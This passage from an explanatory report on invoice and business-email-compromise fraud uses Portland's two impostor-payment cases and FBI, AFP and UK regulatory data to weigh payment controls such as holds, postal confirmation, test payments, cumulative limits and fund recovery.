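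Portland, Oregon, has paid impostors twice in recent years, and the published accounts of the two cases don't describe either impostor pressing for speed before the payment. In April 2022 the city wired a criminal $1.4 million that it owed to Central City Concern, a nonprofit building affordable housing. Ellis (2022), in *Before Portland lost $1.4 million in cyber breach*, reports that the criminal controlled a housing official's mailbox and acted as the nonprofit was about to make a routine request for construction money. In 2025 an impostor spent several weeks getting a water contractor's bank details changed. He became insistent only after the city had blocked the payment, when he called its accounts department ten times to ask where the money was.

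Hurry is still a good reason to stop a payment, but a calm request deserves the same checks.

### Waiting out a hold

Suppose the supplier issues the $180,000 invoice on 1 June, due on 1 July, and the manufacturer waits ten days before paying any new bank account. If the fraudster writes with new bank details on 24 June, the hold runs until 4 July and the payment goes out late. The real supplier might ring to ask why, which would expose the fraud.

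A fraudster who has read the mailbox may know about the hold, since the manufacturer probably explained it when the supplier last changed banks. He can avoid it by writing on 1 June. The table compares two versions of the control from that date.

| Date | The hold simply runs out | The manufacturer also writes to the supplier by post |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Clerk enters the false account and the hold starts | Clerk does the same, and a letter goes to the address in the old contract |
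| 5 June | Nothing happens | Supplier reads the letter and rings to say it has not changed banks |
| 11 June | The false account becomes active | The old account stays in place |
| 1 July | $180,000 goes to the fraudster | $180,000 goes to the supplier |
| 8 July or later | Supplier asks for its money | – |

In the middle column, the 10-day hold ends 20 days before the payment is due. The supplier isn't expecting money yet, so it has no reason to suspect anything during the hold. Lengthening the hold to 30 days would not help much, because the fraudster could wait for the next invoice.

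In the right-hand column, the letter exposes the fraud, and the hold gives the supplier time to answer it. The notice has to bypass the email inbox, because the fraudster would probably see an automatic email saying "your bank details have changed" first and could delete it, as the payroll thieves did with Workday's warnings.

Letters can also sit unopened, so the company has to decide what to do when a supplier doesn't reply. If the new account becomes active unless somebody objects, the fraudster only needs the supplier to miss one letter. If it stays blocked until the supplier confirms the change, waiting doesn't help him. This rule delays the change for honest suppliers who are slow to reply, but the company can keep paying their old account if it is still open.

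Portland had the stricter kind of rule in 2025. According to ENR's *How Portland, Ore., Recovered a Stolen $6.7M Payment Meant for MWH-Kiewit*, someone posing as a manager at the contractor emailed new bank details in February, with a bank's confirmation letter attached. City staff sent a security challenge to the address they had on file for the contractor. Nobody answered, so they did not change the bank details.

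The impostor then tried a different employee, who told him to make the change himself in the city's new supplier portal. The next day he said something had gone wrong and asked for the password reset link again. He received the link and used it to add his own account. Nobody discovered the fraud in the two weeks or so before the city sent $6.7 million on 21 March. The portal had let him get around the block, and waiting another two weeks would not have alerted the real contractor.

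### Small first payments

Some companies send a small sum to a new account and release the rest once the supplier confirms that it has arrived. They have to get that confirmation by calling a number already on file, because a fraudster would confirm receipt by email.

Making the test payment an odd amount doesn't help. If the manufacturer sends $7.43 and asks the payee to state the figure, the fraudster can read it from the mule account. A correct answer proves only that he controls the account he asked the manufacturer to pay.

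Asking "Did you receive $7.43 from us this morning?" sends someone to look at a bank statement, while "Have you changed banks?" invites a quick answer from whoever picks up. If the test payment isn't there, the company has lost $7.43. But the clerk has to make a proper call in either case, so the test adds only a little to a good callback.

The 2022 case in Portland shows how a check that money has arrived can fail. The city treasurer, Brigid O'Callaghan, noticed that the name on the receiving account didn't match the nonprofit's, and asked the housing bureau to make sure its staff had spoken to someone they knew there. Two officials confirmed the details. She released the wire and asked them to check later that day that the money had arrived. Ellis reports that the nonprofit never confirmed receipt. Housing staff thought it had, but they had been corresponding with the impostor. The city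 discovered the theft about a month later, when the criminals tried again.

O'Callaghan had asked the right questions, but the answers came from colleagues who had already been fooled.

### Limits on a new account

A limit on how much a new account can receive protects the company even when all its other checks have failed. Suppose the manufacturer pays no more than $20,000 in total to a changed account until someone confirms the change with the supplier by phone. If the fraudster deceives everyone, he gets $20,000 of the $180,000, even if he knows about the limit.

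The limit has to apply to the account's running total. With a limit of $20,000 per payment, a patient fraudster could collect the whole invoice in nine instalments. Studco, the metal fabricator that sued the credit union, paid its false supplier in four instalments, and a cumulative limit would have stopped the fraud during the first. A fraudster who has read several suppliers' mailboxes could still take $20,000 by posing as each supplier, so a company with many suppliers may want a second limit on the combined total paid to all changed accounts.

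Under an ordinary sign-off rule, the organisation pays the full sum if the manager believes the email. A cumulative limit stays in force until someone obtains confirmation from the supplier. Nobody who has only seen the email should be able to raise the limit.

Payment limits inconvenience honest suppliers, who will complain if they receive $20,000 instead of the $180,000 they expected. A fraudster will also complain, probably in a convincing email from the supplier's mailbox. Either complaint should lead to the phone call that lifts the limit or exposes the fraud.

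A company could also consider its insurance when setting the limit. If its policy pays at most $100,000 for this kind of loss, a $20,000 limit keeps the worst case well within the cover, provided the company has met the policy's other conditions.

### Getting the money back

The FBI tries to freeze stolen transfers through a process it calls the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. When a complaint meets its criteria, staff send the transaction details to a contact at the receiving bank and ask it to freeze the account. If they learn that the money has moved to another bank, they can follow it there. The table combines the FBI's totals for 2025 with the domestic losses in the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*. The attempted sum for foreign transfers is the difference between the two.

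| Destination | Incidents | Attempted theft | Frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| Abroad | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |
| Total | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% |

The 58% is not a victim's chance of getting its money back. The figures also cover crimes other than BEC, such as tech-support scams and hijacked bank accounts, both of which grew as a share of the work in 2025. Even if all 3,900 incidents had been BEC, the process would have covered fewer than one in six of the year's BEC complaints. The cases it took on were probably those reported quickly.

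Treasurers in the AFP survey had mixed results in recovering lost money, and smaller firms did worse. Of the organisations that suffered payments fraud of any kind, 48% of those with revenue below $1 billion recovered less than a tenth of what they lost, compared with 31% of larger ones.

Money can leave a mule account within minutes. In *Following the Fraud*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank, Westmore and Owen (2025) studied payments out of known mule accounts at Lloyds Bank in the summer of 2024. Nearly 28% of the money that came in left within 15 minutes, and another 25% left within an hour. Less than 15% was still there after a day. At that speed, about $85,000 of the manufacturer's $180,000 would remain after an hour and less than $27,000 the next day, before the supplier would have noticed that its payment was late.

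The Lloyds data cover one bank and scams whose victims mostly send less than a company pays a supplier. Thieves took out about a tenth of the money in cash and nearly a fifth by card, and neither is a practical way to empty an account holding $180,000. Large transfers may therefore stay in an account longer, which would help explain how the FBI froze more than half of the money in its cases. Some very large sums have stayed for weeks, usually because a bank had already blocked the account.

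On 25 March 2025, the day Portland's $6.7 million payment was due to settle, the receiving bank, Chase, warned the city's bank, Wells Fargo, that the transfer might be fraudulent. "We have a very short opportunity to cancel this transaction," O'Callaghan wrote to colleagues that afternoon, and within an hour and a half the deputy controller had told staff to block the payment.

The sources differ on what caused the alert. According to the FBI, the same account had received money earlier in March from an older home buyer in Missouri, whom a fake email from a "title company" had tricked into wiring more than $1.3 million. The FBI had asked the bank to freeze the account, so the bank questioned the city's transfer when it arrived. ENR stresses a mistake by the impostor, who emailed on 24 March to say the bank details were wrong and supply another account. The city's lawyer believed the impostor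 had learned that investigators were looking at the first one. Both explanations could be true, and the freeze would explain why he wanted a different account.

The case was a success, but it depended on another victim complaining in time. It also suggests that waiting carries a risk for the fraudster that software doesn't remove. He can keep up the emails indefinitely, but someone else may report the mule account he has named before the payment arrives. The two weeks between the change of bank details and the payment may have helped Portland in this way, though the FBI doesn't say on which day in March it asked for the freeze. If the fraudster switches accounts, he has to send a second change of bank details within weeks of the first, which should worry any payments team.

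Freezing money is also quicker than returning it. The FBI seized $6,748,680 on 16 April, while it was still in the account (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Oregon, *United States Files Forfeiture Action to Recover $6.7 Million in Stolen Funds*, 2025). The city got it back in late August (Peel, *City Recovers $6.7 Million From Scam That Targeted the Water Bureau*, 2025).

Other victims had to rely on luck or the courts. The home buyers who wired $449,000 to a fake attorney in August 2025 reported it to their bank, and their real attorneys made no progress with the receiving bank. The full amount was still there when the FBI asked for a freeze. In Portland's earlier case, the $1.4 million went to an East Coast account and was gone by the time anyone looked. A workers' union in Massachusetts sent $6.4 million to a fake investment manager in January 2023, and the thieves moved it through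 other accounts, according to Insurance Journal's *$5 Million Recovered for Union Hit by Spoofed Email* (2025). The Justice Department filed a court case in June 2024 and secured about $5.3 million in April 2025, more than two years after the theft.

The FBI tells victims to contact their own bank immediately, ask for a recall and offer the indemnity documents it needs, which protect a bank that returns money to the wrong party. It also tells them to file a complaint with full transaction details, whatever the amount. A company can take these steps only once it knows about the fraud. The manufacturer could find out much sooner by calling the supplier on the day of the first payment to any changed account, instead of waiting a week or more for the supplier to complain.

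### Instant payments

Recall works only if the payment is slow enough to catch. According to the Federal Reserve's *Fraud and instant payments*, an instant payment finishes in seconds, the payer can't cancel it, and the payee can withdraw the money immediately. The $180,000 invoice could be paid over RTP, one of the two American instant networks, which carries payments of up to $10 million (Wolters Kluwer, 2025). Both networks have recently reported record volumes, according to PaymentsJournal's *Stopping Fraud in Real-Time Payments Before It Starts*.

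Criminals don't yet use instant payments much against companies. In the AFP survey, 6% of organisations hit by email fraud reported that it involved instant payments, up from 3% the year before. The payer usually chooses the method, so a company can refuse to use an instant network for the first payment to a changed account. Banks on FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant network, can also set lower value limits and refuse payments to listed accounts. A list that included the Chase account would have stopped an instant payment from Portland, but only after the Missouri complaint.

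### When the bank waits instead

British banks have had more time to stop suspicious payments since 30 October 2024. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), a bank may hold a payment until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order, if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer has committed fraud. By the end of the next business day, it must establish those grounds and, unless the law forbids it, tell the payer about the delay. An unusual payment isn't automatically suspicious. The bank must also cover interest and charges that the delay causes its customer, which discourages it from holding payments without good reason.

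If the manufacturer were British and ordered the payment on Wednesday 1 July, the bank could hold it until the end of Tuesday 7 July. Most suppliers wouldn't have started chasing a late invoice by then. The bank can use the time to contact the payer, the police or the receiving bank, but the payer's clerk would say that the payment is genuine, as Lien told Wells Fargo. The receiving bank is a better source because it knows who holds the account. The FCA encourages banks to share information about delayed payments but doesn't require them to.

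Some of the businesses most exposed to invoice fraud may not have this protection. The rule applies only to sterling payments within the UK, so it doesn't cover payments to suppliers abroad. Companies larger than a microenterprise can agree with their bank to opt out, and a finance director who dislikes late payments might do so without thinking about fraud.

There is little evidence yet on how well the payment-delay law works. Frontier Economics found that stronger fraud controls had added some friction to British payments, with limited evidence of wider harm, but it did not evaluate this law. The FCA asked banks to record how long they delay each payment and whether it eventually goes through. Those records could show how many frauds the extra days stop and how many of the delayed payments were legitimate.
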